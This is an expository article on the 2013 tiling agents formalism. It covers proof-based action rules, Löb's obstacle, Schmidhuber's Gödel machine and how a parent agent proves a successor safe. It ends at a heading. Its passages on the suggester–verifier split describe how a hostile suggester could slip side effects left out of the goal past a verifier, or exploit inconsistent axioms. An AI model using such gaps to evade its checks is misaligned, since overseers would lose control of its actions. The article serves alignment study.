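# The 2013 tiling agents formalism: acting on proof, licensing successors, and what it means to tile

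## Proof, self-modification and the question before 2013

The tiling agents formalism is a mathematical model of an agent that acts only on what it has proved and that may build other agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Marcello Herreshoff set it out in a draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They posted the draft on 6 June 2013 and revised it on 7 October. The agent's only goal is a yes-or-no condition on the world. It may build a successor if it can prove that doing so meets the same standard it applies to its other actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to know whether an agent can ever prove this about a successor that reasons exactly as it does. If it can, the design repeats from one generation to the next like tiles across a floor, hence the name.

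The obstacle was the old problem in mathematical logic of how much a proof system can prove about its own proofs.

### Theories, proofs and the box

A formal theory consists of axioms, which are sentences accepted without proof, and rules of inference, which yield new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each entry is an axiom or follows from earlier entries by a rule. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a short program can check it line by line.

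The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a symbol 0 and a symbol S for "the next number after", so 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. Two of its axioms govern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y). These are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2. The second axiom turns S0 + S0 into S(S0 + 0), and the first turns S0 + 0 into S0, which gives SS0. Other axioms cover multiplication and induction, the principle that if a property holds of 0, and holds of the next number whenever it holds of a given number, then it holds of every number.

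PA is a theory of numbers, but it can also express statements about proofs, using a method Kurt Gödel found in 1931 for making numbers stand for sentences. Suppose the symbols 0, S and = have the codes 1, 2 and 3. The sentence S0 = S0 then becomes the list 2, 1, 3, 2, 1. Using these entries as exponents of successive primes turns the list into a single number, 2² × 3¹ × 5³ × 7² × 11¹ = 808,500, and factorising that number recovers the sentence. A proof is a list of sentences, so it can be coded as a number in the same way. Because checking a proof is mechanical, PA can express "p is the code of a proof of the sentence with code n" as a relation between numbers, in terms of addition and multiplication. It can therefore also express "there is such a p" as a sentence of arithmetic.

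Logicians use a box to abbreviate claims of provability. For any sentence φ (phi), □φ means that a proof of φ exists in the theory under discussion.

It is easy to confuse φ, □φ and the fact that some agent believes φ, but the subject depends on distinguishing them. If φ is 1 + 1 = 2, then φ is a claim about numbers, while □φ is the claim that 1 + 1 = 2 can be proved from the axioms and rules, whether or not anyone has written the proof down. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff write A ⊩ 1 + 1 = 2 for the claim that a particular agent A has actually concluded that 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that has just started running has concluded nothing, although 1 + 1 = 2 is both true and provable. An agent with a false axiom might conclude that 1 + 1 = 3, which would be provable in its theory despite being false.

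In the 2013 model, agents conclude only what they have proved, so an observer who learns that agent A has concluded φ can infer □φ. Whether the observer can also infer φ depends on how trustworthy A's theory is.

### Soundness and consistency

This kind of trust can mean believing that a theory is sound or, more weakly, that it is consistent. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. A sound theory is always consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can prove false sentences. For example, if PA is consistent, then the theory formed by adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is also consistent (by a theorem of Gödel's described below), even though the new axiom is false.

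PA can prove a fair amount about its own proofs. Logicians collect the basic facts under the name of the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb provability conditions, in which the arrow means "if ... then":

- If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- PA proves □φ → □□φ.
- PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).

If PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. PA can also prove that if φ and φ → ψ are provable, then ψ is provable. But PA does not prove every sentence of the form □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ". These sentences, one for each φ, make up the soundness schema, and most people who use PA believe all of them.

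One instance is enough to see this. Put 0 = 1 in place of φ. PA already proves that 0 = 1 is false, so "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" comes down to "0 = 1 is not provable", which is just the statement that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, also from 1931, rules out a proof of that statement in PA, provided PA is consistent. The result is not special to PA: according to *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users*, no mathematical system in common use can prove itself free of contradictions. A stronger theory can prove that PA is consistent, but then the same doubt attaches to the stronger theory. (Löb's theorem, a result of 1955, extends the ban from 0 = 1 to every sentence that the theory does not already prove.)

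This is mostly harmless for working mathematicians, who simply trust PA. It becomes a practical problem for a machine that may act only on what its theory proves and that needs to prove that another machine's proofs can be trusted.

### Rewriting oneself and building a successor

Such a need arises as soon as an agent can change its own code. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treat self-modification as a case of building something, so it doesn't need a separate theory. In their example, a person who wants a road to a certain city to exist might attach stronger arms to their own body to lift the paving stones into place. They could also build a new creature with stronger arms and the same wish for a road, and let it take their place. Both options serve the person's goal equally well.

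The translation works for small changes as well as large ones. An agent that speeds up one subroutine is building a successor identical to itself except for that subroutine, then handing over to it. Leaving its code alone counts as choosing an identical successor. With this translation, the agent no longer needs a separate theory of itself, because a successor is part of the world and building one is an action whose consequences the agent can try to work out.

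The builder needs a creature that shares its goal, because a strong creature that does not want the road is no help. The creature also has to reason well, or it may convince itself that the stones belong in the river. The builder therefore needs some grounds for expecting the creature's conclusions to be right, including conclusions about matters the builder has never considered. If the builder could foresee every decision the creature will face, it could settle them all in advance and would have little use for a creature that thinks.

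### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that rewrites itself on the basis of proofs. Its program has two parts. One part interacts with the environment by whatever method its makers gave it, which may be a poor one. The other part searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what its makers know about the environment, and a utility function u, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect from the present to the end of its lifetime.

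The proof searcher produces pairs, each made up of a candidate program, *switchprog*, and a proof. It looks for a proof that ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. Leaving out some notation, the target theorem has the form

u(the state at time t₁, with the switch on) > u(the state at time t₁, with the switch off).

When the switch is on, control passes to *switchprog*, which may overwrite any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher; otherwise the machine carries on as before. The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking the theorem takes time. The machine turns the switch on once it has found such a proof and confirmed that t₁ has not yet passed. A relaxed version of the rule replaces > with ≥, so the machine changes itself whenever it has proved that the change will not make things worse. Both versions are instances of what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call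 meliorizing, which means replacing the current program whenever a new one is shown to be better. They have objections to meliorizing that are separate from the matter of trust.

Schmidhuber argues that stopping the search at the first improvement is not greedy, because the machine compares switching with continuing to search, including all the better rewrites it might later find. A proof that switching now is worth more therefore already takes the option of waiting into account. He states this as a global optimality theorem, which holds "assuming consistency of the underlying formal system". He accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, however large, but thinks this should worry nobody, since humans could not do much without a proof either.

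An obvious worry is that the first rewrite might be fine but the fifth disastrous. Schmidhuber says people often raise this objection, and he answers that the design fully addresses it. The machine makes its first change only if it can prove that the change is useful, taking into account all the later changes it makes possible. In his account, a single proof covers the whole sequence, so self-improvement, improvement of the improver and so on become a single level.

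This correctly describes what the first proof has to establish, but he doesn't examine whether the machine's axioms allow such a proof. His own example of an easy case is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. Presumably this is useful because the faster searcher will find more proofs, and hence more good rewrites, in the time available. To prove that, the machine has to show that if its faster version finds a proof that some further rewrite is an improvement, then that rewrite is an improvement. If φ stands for "this rewrite is an improvement" and □φ for "φ is provable in the machine's own theory", the machine needs □φ → φ for every rewrite that the faster version might come across.

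The machine has no difficulty with a rewrite whose proof it already has, because it can check the proof and get φ directly. But a faster searcher is valuable for the proofs that nobody has found yet, and for those the machine would have to rely on its theory in general, which theories like PA do not allow. The optimality theorem's assumption of consistency does not help, because Schmidhuber makes it from outside, as a mathematician writing about the machine, and the machine cannot derive it from its axioms. Strictly, the theorem needs soundness rather than just consistency, because a consistent theory with a false axiom could prove that a ruinous rewrite is useful.

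A Gödel machine can still rewrite itself in some cases. Schmidhuber describes an environment where the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly, and a machine that starts with a long, unrewarded set-up phase. A short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing. It can make that rewrite because the proof doesn't rely on any later proofs. The same is true if the machine speeds up its proof searcher and commits to spending the saved time on its ordinary task instead of on more proof search. There may also be a roundabout proof for the harder cases that nobody has thought of. The argument therefore shows only that the machine cannot use the natural reason for improving its proof searcher. That is still awkward, because the main advantage Schmidhuber claims over Marcus Hutter's earlier designs, whose proof searchers are fixed, is that the searcher can be improved.

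### From the 2011 talk to the 2013 draft

Yudkowsky raised the problem publicly in a 2011 talk, as the first on his list of open problems in Friendly AI, his term for AI that reliably acts for the good of humanity. According to Benja Fallenstein's *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012), he asked how an AI could, despite Löb's theorem, hand over to an improved expected utility maximizer that accepts no less mathematics than its predecessor did. An expected utility maximizer is an agent that picks whichever action scores best on average by its own measure.

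The last condition makes the question hard. A parent whose theory is PA plus axioms to the effect that PA can be trusted can vouch for a successor that uses PA alone. But the successor lacks those axioms, so any agent it builds must have a still weaker theory. Yudkowsky compared the strength of such an agent's theory to a telomere, the cap on a chromosome that gets shorter each time a cell divides. He wanted an AI that could rewrite itself completely "without decreasing the amount of trust it had in math" with each rewrite.

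Fallenstein's August 2012 post on the discussion site LessWrong took up a toy version of this, a game against Professor Quirrell. The player starts with a score of one, the professor picks a computer program and reveals its source code, and the player then has three options, one of which is to take the winnings so far. Fallenstein reported knowing exactly one trick for such problems and being surprised that it "more or less just worked", but a reader with the username vi21maobk9vp helped to find a fault in the proof. A day after the first post, Fallenstein posted *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*, a second attempt with a simpler proof, and asked readers to check it. The trick was a general way around diagonalization, the construction of sentences that refer to their own provability, on which Gödel's and Löb's theorems both rest.

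Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did the first research on their own, then refined it with Paul Christiano and Mihály Bárász at a workshop in November 2012. Christiano took a different approach there, assigning probabilities to sentences, whereas the Gödel machine and the tiling agents require proofs. *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Open Philanthropy's record of a discussion between MIRI and a grantmaker, reports that Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI described this "probabilistic metamathematics" as the result of the November workshop and said that Christiano had been developing it further. A larger group, which now included Fallenstein, continued the proof-based work at a second workshop in April 2013, and the draft appeared about two months later.

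## The agent, its goal and the rule for acting

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff begin with about the simplest world in which one agent could have reason to trust another. The world is known, meaning that the agent's theory correctly describes how the world starts and the laws by which it changes. It is also deterministic, so each state leads to exactly one next state, and closed, so nothing enters from outside and the agent needs no sensors. If the agent doesn't know something about the future, it is only because it hasn't finished the calculation.

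The world contains "transistors", simple parts that an agent can assemble into other agents. Acts is the set of actions open to an agent, which may include writing a number into memory or arranging transistors to form a new agent.

The agent cares only about a goal G, a condition on outcomes that either holds or doesn't. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's example, two registers (memory cells that each hold a number) start at 0, and G is the condition that their final numbers have a sum of 8 and a product of 12. One action in Acts, written (2, 6), puts 2 in the first register and 6 in the second. This achieves G, since 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. So does (6, 2), and the agent has no reason to prefer either. It is a satisficing agent, which accepts any action that meets a fixed standard instead of looking for the best one.

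A designer can still build a quantity into a yes-or-no goal. If U is a score, for example, G can be the condition that U is at least 7. But an agent with that goal treats scores of 7 and 7,000 as equally good.

### The rule

The agent's action criterion is the condition that must hold before it performs an action. In its first form, it reads as follows for every action b in Acts:

b ⇒ A0 ⊩ (b → G)

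In words, if agent A0 performs b, then A0 has concluded that performing b leads to G. The draft numbers agents from the youngest up, starting at 0, so A0's builder would be A1. In the formula, b stands for the sentence "A0 performs b". The turnstile ⊩ marks what the agent has concluded, which in this model means proved.

The single arrow → is part of the sentence A0 has proved about the registers, which is that if A0 writes (2, 6), then the sum will be 8 and the product 12. The double arrow ⇒ is part of a description of A0 from outside, given by someone such as its programmer or a parent agent that is thinking of building it. A0 can obey the rule without having proved anything about whether it does.

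The single arrow is the ordinary "if ... then" of mathematical logic, which is false only when the first part is true and the second part false. It does not require that b cause G. Suppose that another machine is certain to write (2, 6) after A0 has finished, whatever A0 does. Then A0 can prove G outright, so it can prove b → G for every b, and the rule permits any action at all. This does no harm in the model, since G will come true anyway. (The arrow also makes b → G true whenever A0 does not perform b, and later revisions of the rule had to deal with actions licensed by such an empty conditional.)

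*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein's technical note from a December 2013 workshop, explains how an actual program could follow the rule. The agent is a program that returns an action, and b becomes the arithmetical sentence that this program halts and returns the value b. The program has to look for proofs of sentences about itself, so its source code must contain a description of that source code. Quining, a standard technique for writing programs that can reproduce their own text, makes this possible.

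The note also gives a nearly minimal example, a program that can return 0 or 1 and achieves its goal if and only if it returns 1. The sentence to prove for action 1 is "if the program returns 1, then the program returns 1", which has a one-line proof. The sentence for action 0 is "if the program returns 0, then the program returns 1". If the program returns 0, that sentence is false, and no sound theory can prove it. A program that follows the rule and reasons in a sound theory therefore never returns 0.

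Fallenstein writes the rule with a different symbol, the plain turnstile ⊢, which means that a theory proves something. Taken literally, that formula is slightly less strict than the draft's. An agent that wrote (2, 6) on a hunch would satisfy it, because a proof that (2, 6) works exists whether or not the agent has found it. The draft's version requires the agent to have reached the conclusion itself, and so does the note's description of the rule in words.

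The stricter version has a drawback, which Weaver (2013) illustrates in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* with a machine that may perform a certain action once it has verified a certain sentence, φ. The formal proof of φ might be astronomically long, even though a short argument shows that the proof exists. The machine can then prove that φ is provable, □φ, but can't write out the proof. To infer φ from □φ, it would need an instance of the soundness schema, □φ → φ, which it lacks. So it isn't permitted to act, even though the outcome of the calculation is known.

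### What the rule guarantees

If A0's theory is sound, then G holds whenever A0 performs an action. Suppose A0 performs an action b. By the rule, A0 has concluded b → G. Since A0 concludes only what it has proved, b → G is a theorem of its theory, and soundness makes it true. A0 performed b, so G holds.

Only the step from theorem to truth depends on whether the axioms are true. If A0's theory contained the false axiom that the second register adds 4 to any number written into it, A0 could prove that (2, 2) would leave 2 and 6 in the registers, and the rule would let it act. The registers would then hold 2 and 2, and A0 would have failed even though it followed its rule exactly.

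An observer who trusts A0's axioms can easily make this argument. The licensing proof depends on whether a parent can make it within its own theory, for a successor it has not yet built.

### Permission without compulsion

The double arrow is a one-way implication. If A0 acts, it has a proof, but having a proof does not imply that it will act. Weaver calls the machine "licensed" to perform the action, meaning that it is permitted but not required to do so. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes the same condition when it says that the 2013 agents "must prove that their actions achieve some criteria".

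An agent that never acts therefore obeys the rule. In Fallenstein's two-action example, a program that runs forever without returning a value also obeys it. The rule guarantees that the agent will not act and fail, but it does not guarantee that the agent will act.

The rule permits A0 to perform an action it has proved to achieve G, but doesn't require it to. A0 can prove that (2, 6) achieves G and also that (6, 2) does, and it can't leave the registers in both states. A requirement to act would therefore need a further rule for choosing between licensed actions and for deciding when to stop looking for more. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff leave both questions open, which keeps the model simple. To show that its successor is safe, a parent can ignore how the successor chooses, as long as every action it might choose has been proved to achieve G.

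The rule concerns only the action the agent takes, so the agent also does not need to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. An earlier design by Vladimir Slepnev instead tries to prove how much utility each available action would yield, then takes the action with the highest proven utility. Fallenstein points out that such an agent can choose badly even if its theory is sound, because it can rely on a statement about another action that is true only because the agent does not take that action. The 2013 agent avoids this problem because it never compares its options.

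### The null outcome

The first form of the rule is too strict in practice. An agent that has not yet found suitable numbers has to do something in the meantime, even if it only waits. Waiting leaves the registers at 0, which does not achieve G. If Acts includes waiting, the rule forbids it, and the agent may have no permitted action.

The problem is worse for an agent building other agents. A parent usually can't tell in advance whether its successor will find a proof to act on. If the parent had to prove that building the successor leads to G, it would then have to refuse to build it, even if the worst the successor could do was sit idle.

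Both difficulties come from treating all failures alike. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff distinguish between failures by attaching payoffs to the register example. The outcome is worth $20 if the registers meet the goal, $0 if they stay as they were, and -$1000 if they hold any other pair of numbers. Filling the registers with the wrong numbers is therefore much worse than leaving them alone, though both fail to achieve G.

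The draft calls the harmless kind of failure the null outcome and writes it ∅. (Mathematicians normally use this symbol for the empty set, which has nothing to do with its meaning here.) In the null outcome the agent has not achieved G, but nothing important has been disturbed. The revised rule accepts either result, with ∨ standing for "or":

b ⇒ A0 ⊩ (b → (∅ ∨ G))

Now A0 may perform b only if it has concluded that b leads either to the null outcome ∅ or to the goal G. This still permits every action that the old rule allowed, because anything that leads to G also leads to "∅ or G". The new rule gives a weaker guarantee that, if the agent's theory is sound, any action it takes will either achieve the goal or do no harm.

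The difference shows up when one applies both rules to three of the options:

| Action | Registers afterwards | Sum and product | Payoff | Licensed by b → G? | Licensed by b → (∅ ∨ G)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write (2, 6) | 2 and 6 | 8 and 12 | $20 | Yes | Yes |
| Write (4, 4) | 4 and 4 | 8 and 16 | −$1000 | No | No |
| No write | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | $0 | No | Yes |

For (2, 6), A0 needs a description of what writing does and the facts that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. From these it proves b → G, which implies b → (∅ ∨ G). Writing (4, 4) gives the right sum but the wrong product, and it isn't the null outcome because it changes the registers. A sound theory therefore can't prove that an agent that does write (4, 4) will end up with "∅ or G", so the agent has no licence to write it. Doing nothing passes the second rule but not the first, because it produces ∅ rather than G.

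The write counts as a single action that fills both registers. If A0 had to fill them one at a time, it could write the 2 only after proving that it would go on to write the 6, since stopping halfway costs $1000. It would have to prove something about its own later behaviour, which is a small version of the problem a parent faces with its successor.

The new rule always lets A0 decline to act, but it doesn't let A0 take a bet that is only probably good. In a harder version of the task, A0 might find a promising pair of numbers and be 99 per cent sure that they are right, but not have completed the proof. An agent that weighed payoffs by their probabilities would go ahead, because it would expect to gain 0.99 × $20 − 0.01 × $1000 = $9.80. With these payoffs the bet is worth taking at any confidence above about 98 per cent, but without a proof A0 may not take it even at 99.9 per cent. A0 would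 be just as cautious if a wrong answer cost one dollar instead of $1000.

The rule also depends on there being a harmless default. Leaving the two registers alone is harmless in this particular world, but if their owner charged $1000 for an unanswered question, inaction would no longer be null, and an agent that could find no proof would have no harmless option. The model takes ∅ as given, but somebody has to define "nothing important has been disturbed" in terms that a proof can use. This is easy for two registers, since both must still contain 0, but it would be a large part of the work for a machine that acts in a house or a city.

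### The suggester and the verifier

The rule leaves open how the agent finds its actions and proofs. Since a proof is much easier to check than to find, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe an agent in two parts. A suggester proposes an action and a proof that it meets the criterion, and a verifier checks the proof line by line. Only the verifier can start an action. The suggester can be large, clever and poorly understood, because the agent's safety depends only on the verifier.

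*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) defines a version of this arrangement precisely. The agent makes one observation and then takes one action. It has a fallback policy, which fixes a default action for each possible observation. The suggester is a program that receives the observation and returns either an error or an action with a formal proof. The proof must show that the action's expected utility, or average score, is at least as high as the default action's. If the suggester returns a valid proof, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise, it takes the default.

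Such an agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, because it either takes the default action or takes another that its theory has proved to be no worse. As in the 2013 model, this holds only if the theory's theorems are true. But this agent compares an action with the default action, whereas the 2013 agent judges it against a fixed goal.

Fallenstein and Soares connect the two parts with a phrase from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who hoped for an AI that was "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The verifier and the fallback make the AI almost certainly not destructive. Perhaps nobody knows how to write down a policy that solves the world's most pressing problems, but "do nothing" is easy to write down and unlikely to destroy anything. The suggester is meant to make the AI probably beneficial. Its designers need some reason to hope that it will find good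 actions, but they don't have to trust it fully.

In the 2013 model, a bad suggester can keep the agent from achieving its goal, but it can't make the agent do damage. If it proposes (4, 4) with a forged proof, the proof must contain an invalid step, such as 4 × 4 = 12, and the verifier rejects it. If it knows about (2, 6) but doesn't propose it, the registers stay at 0 and the outcome is ∅. Withholding facts can't make a bad action look good either, because a valid proof from true axioms remains valid whatever else turns out to be true. Logicians call this property monotonicity. The split between suggester and verifier stops being safe once an agent works with probabilities, because new evidence can lower them.

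This protection covers only what G and ∅ mention. When several actions achieve G, the suggester decides which of them reach the verifier. The choice between (2, 6) and (6, 2) is harmless, but if one way of filling the registers also wiped a disk that G left out, a hostile suggester could propose it every time, with a valid proof. Within the model this doesn't count as damage, since the agent cares only about G. Anyone who used the design would have to put everything they cared about into G and ∅.

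A hostile suggester could also exploit a flaw in the axioms. Fallenstein and Soares note that a verifier with an inconsistent theory might approve any policy at all if the suggester happened to produce a proof that used the inconsistency. The flaw might go unnoticed for a long time if the suggester only looked for sensible proofs, but a more powerful suggester would be more likely to come across it.

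Because of this division of labour, a parent can check a successor of this kind before building it by reading its source code and confirming that no action gets past the verifier without a valid proof. The parent doesn't have to understand the suggester or predict which actions it will find.

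## How a parent proves a successor safe to build

Suppose that the agent that wants the registers filled has no way of writing to them. This agent, A1, does have a supply of transistors, and it can assemble them into a second agent, A0, that can write. A1 still wants the two numbers to have a sum of 8 and a product of 12, and its rule still lets it act only on a proof that the result will be ∅ or G. If B0 stands for the sentence "A1 builds A0", then A1 may go ahead only when

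A1 ⊩ (B0 → (∅ ∨ G))

A1 licenses A0 by proving the sentence in brackets. As Weaver puts it, an agent in this position wants general permission to delegate actions to a second agent, not a licence for one particular action. Before A0 exists, A1 has to justify whatever A0 will end up writing.

For simplicity, suppose A0 follows the first, stricter form of the rule, so it writes a pair of numbers only if it has proved that the write leads to G. Its set of actions, Acts0, contains only writes, so leaving the registers alone counts as not acting. T0 and T1 are the theories in which A0 and A1 reason, and □0φ means that T0 proves φ.

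### What the parent has to establish

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's proof has three premises, which concern A0's design, A0's theory and what happens if A0 stays idle.

The design premise is that A0 acts only on a proof. A1 can establish this by reading A0's circuit diagram and confirming that no signal reaches the registers except through the verifier. It also has to confirm that the verifier checks both that a proof is valid and that it is about the proposed write. If the verifier checked only validity, the suggester could submit (4, 4) with a valid proof about (2, 6), and the wrong numbers would go into the registers. The design premise would then be false, and a parent with a sound theory could not prove it.

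The trust premise is that if T0 proves that an action leads to G, then the action does lead to G. A1 needs it because the design premise is only about proofs, whereas A1's goal is about registers. Weaver states the requirement more broadly for a machine that rewrites itself, saying that any theorem it proves after the change should be true. A1 only has to trust T0 about sentences of the form "if A0 writes this pair, then G", because A0's other theorems, such as those about prime numbers, have no effect on the registers unless they help to prove a sentence of that form.

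Fallenstein and Soares show how to cover all those sentences at once. They give each action a code number and use a formula with a blank in it, φ(n), which here would stand for "if A0 performs action number n, then G". The premise becomes "for every n, if T0 proves φ(n), then φ(n)". A1 can assert this without looking at any particular pair of numbers.

A parent can't settle the trust premise by examining a circuit diagram, because two machines can have equally careful verifiers and differ only in the axioms the verifiers accept. If one set of axioms contains a contradiction, every sentence follows from it, including the sentence that writing (4, 4) leads to G. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) therefore counts the consistency of the successor's theory among the things each parent must prove.

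Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it would be enough here if T0 also contained a correct description of the world. If A0 wrote (4, 4), T0 could then prove by calculation that A0 had done so and that the product was 16. A consistent T0 could not also prove that the write led to G. But A1 would still have to prove that T0 is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem it can't do that in T0.

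A1 therefore needs a stronger theory than A0. In the rest of this example, T1 consists of T0 plus the soundness schema for T0, which makes the trust premise an axiom. (If both agents used the same theory, Löb's theorem would block the premise.)

The idle premise is that if A1 builds A0 and A0 never writes anything, the outcome is ∅. A1 again checks this by inspection, but it has to inspect more than A0. It must rule out that another machine will write to the registers, and that it will disturb them itself while building A0. If the only spare transistors were inside the registers, for example, A1 would have to take the registers apart to build A0, so they would change even if A0 stayed idle. In a closed world with known laws, A1 has everything it needs to check this.

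### The proof

A1 proves each of the following lines in T1. Here ∀b means "for every action b in Acts0", and b alone again stands for the sentence "A0 performs b".

1. B0 → ∀b (b → □0(b → G)). If A1 builds A0, then A0 performs an action only if T0 proves that the action leads to G. (This is the design premise.)
2. ∀b (□0(b → G) → (b → G)). If T0 proves that an action leads to G, then it does. (This is the trust premise.)
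3. B0 → ∀b (b → (b → G)). If A1 builds A0 and A0 performs an action, then it is true that the action leads to G.
4. B0 → ∀b (b → G). If A1 builds A0, then any action A0 performs leads to G.
5. B0 → (A0 acts → G). If A1 builds A0 and A0 does anything at all, G results.
6. B0 → (A0 does not act → ∅). If A1 builds A0 and A0 does nothing, the null outcome results. (This is the idle premise.)
7. B0 → (∅ ∨ G). If A1 builds A0, the result is ∅ or G.

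Line 3 follows from the design premise, that A0 has a proof for any action it performs, and the trust premise, that what the proof establishes is true. Line 4 only removes a repetition, since b and "if b, then G" together imply G. Line 5 restates line 4 for the case in which A0 performs some action. In the final step, the outcome is G if A0 acts and ∅ if it doesn't, so it is always ∅ or G. A1 has now proved what its rule requires, so it may build A0.

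Almost all of this is routine. An agent without the trust premise could still prove lines 1 and 6, and would know that A0 will write only what T0 proves to be right. But it could not conclude anything about the registers from that.

### Idle successors and inert ones

A0's rule mentions only G, but the conclusion also includes ∅ because A0 might stay idle. A1 could remove ∅ only by proving that A0 will act, which it usually can't do in advance. A parent therefore needs ∅ in its own rule even when its successor's rule omits it.

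The conclusion is the same if A0 follows the revised rule, which lets it act on a proof of "∅ or G". Line 5 then gives "∅ or G" if A0 acts, and line 6 gives ∅ if it doesn't, so "∅ or G" holds either way.

Because the rule allows ∅, it also licenses successors that do nothing. Suppose A1 considers wiring its transistors into a lump with no connection to the registers. A1 can prove that the lump will never write anything, so the registers will stay at 0. Building the lump therefore leads to ∅, and hence to "∅ or G", so the rule licenses the lump by the same criterion as A0.

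The lump is the easier of the two to license. A1 doesn't need the trust premise, because the lump has no theory and proves nothing. A parent that could not license any successor that reasons could still build any number of inert devices. The rule would even let A1 use its last transistors on a lump and lose all hope of achieving G, because in this example ∅ means only that both registers still contain 0, regardless of wasted parts.

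The same holds for less obviously useless successors, such as an agent with a flawless verifier but a suggester that never proposes anything, or one whose verifier is so strict that it rejects every proof. A licence is evidence that a successor is safe, not that it is useful. To get a useful successor, a designer would have to rely on A1's suggester to propose good designs, or add a rule that ranks the licensed ones.

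An agent can also fail to get anything done because it trusts its successors too much, whereas A1 can build its lump without trusting anything. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a set of notes from a MIRI workshop, describes a design in which each agent believes that its future self will achieve the goal, and so keeps putting it off forever.

### Approving what one cannot foresee

None of the seven lines gives the numbers that A0 will write. A0's actions appear only as the b in "for every action b" or under the general description "A0 acts". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require a parent to reason this way, and they call the requirement the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. A parent should be able to approve a successor without working out what the successor will do, because it often won't be able to.

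They illustrate the principle with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making the predicted moves, according to *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a former website that explained topics in mathematics and AI. Deep Blue's programmers could not play that well, so they cannot have known its moves in advance. But they did know how it searched through the possible continuations of a game, which gave them what Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, calls a "well-justified but abstract belief" that it was trying to win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that an observer can become surer of the result of a game while becoming less sure of the program's next move.

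The register problem doesn't show why this matters, because it is easy enough for A1 to solve itself. The numbers must be the two solutions of x² − 8x + 12 = 0, which are 2 and 6. Once A1 had found them, it would have no use for a successor that reasons, because it could build a simple device that writes (2, 6) and stops, and license it without trusting T0.

If G instead requires the registers to hold two numbers greater than 1 whose product is a certain 600-digit number, A1 may not know the factors and may lack the time or memory to find them. The licensing proof still works and is barely longer than before, because it never mentioned particular numbers. Even without knowing the factors or whether A0 will find them, A1 can prove that if A0 writes anything, it will write only correct factors.

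The usual theory of rational choice is hard to reconcile with the Vingean principle. Its textbook method for a series of decisions is backward induction, which works from the last decision to the first, so an agent can't evaluate its first step until it has settled what it would do at every later one. With three options at each of ten steps, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible courses of action. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* calls an agent Vingean if it can choose an action without having fully planned its later ones, and suggests that any agent with limited computing power must be Vingean.

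MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a report by Fallenstein and Soares, argues for studying agents that act on proofs because an agent must reason about smarter successors in abstract terms. The framework of expected utility maximization does not reflect this, it says, but a proof about all of a successor's possible actions does. It concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but presents such proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

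The principle covers only choices within a known set of actions. A1 can leave open which pair A0 will write, but it must have identified every way A0 could affect the registers. If A0 could also change them by overheating nearby wires, and A1 had left this out of Acts0, the phrase "for every action b" would not cover it.

### The grandparent

Suppose next that an agent A2 is considering whether to build A1. A2 has transistors of its own but no access to the registers, and its theory T2 consists of T1 plus the soundness schema for T1. Its rule has the same form as A1's. Let B1 stand for "A2 builds A1", and let b now range over Acts1, A1's actions, which consist of building A0 and building various other machines. A2 needs the same three premises as before, one generation up:

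- B1 → ∀b (b → □1(b → (∅ ∨ G))). If A2 builds A1, then A1 performs an action only if T1 proves that the action leads to ∅ or G.
- ∀b (□1(b → (∅ ∨ G)) → (b → (∅ ∨ G))). If T1 proves that one of A1's actions leads to ∅ or G, then it does.
- B1 → (A1 does not act → ∅). If A2 builds A1 and A1 builds nothing, the null outcome results.

A2 concludes from the design premise and the trust premise that anything A1 does leads to ∅ or G. It concludes from the idle premise that if A1 does nothing, ∅ results. Since the outcome is ∅ or G in both cases, A2 has proved B1 → (∅ ∨ G) and may build A1.

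A2's proof starts from a successor whose rule uses "∅ or G" and ends with the same formula. A great-grandparent A3 can therefore reuse the proof with every number raised by one, and so can A4 in turn, as long as each builder's theory is one step stronger than that of the agent it builds. Only A0, the youngest agent in the example, has a rule that uses G alone, and it could have used "∅ or G" too.

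A2 never considers A0 and may not know that such a machine is possible. If A1 builds A0, it will have a proof in T1 that doing so leads to ∅ or G, and A2 has already accepted such proofs as reliable. A2 has in effect accepted T0 as well, because T1 contains the soundness schema for T0 as axioms and could not be sound if those axioms were false.

A2 inspects only the design of A1. If it also had to examine every machine that A1 might build, and every machine those might build, its task would grow with each generation.

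### Building as an ordinary action

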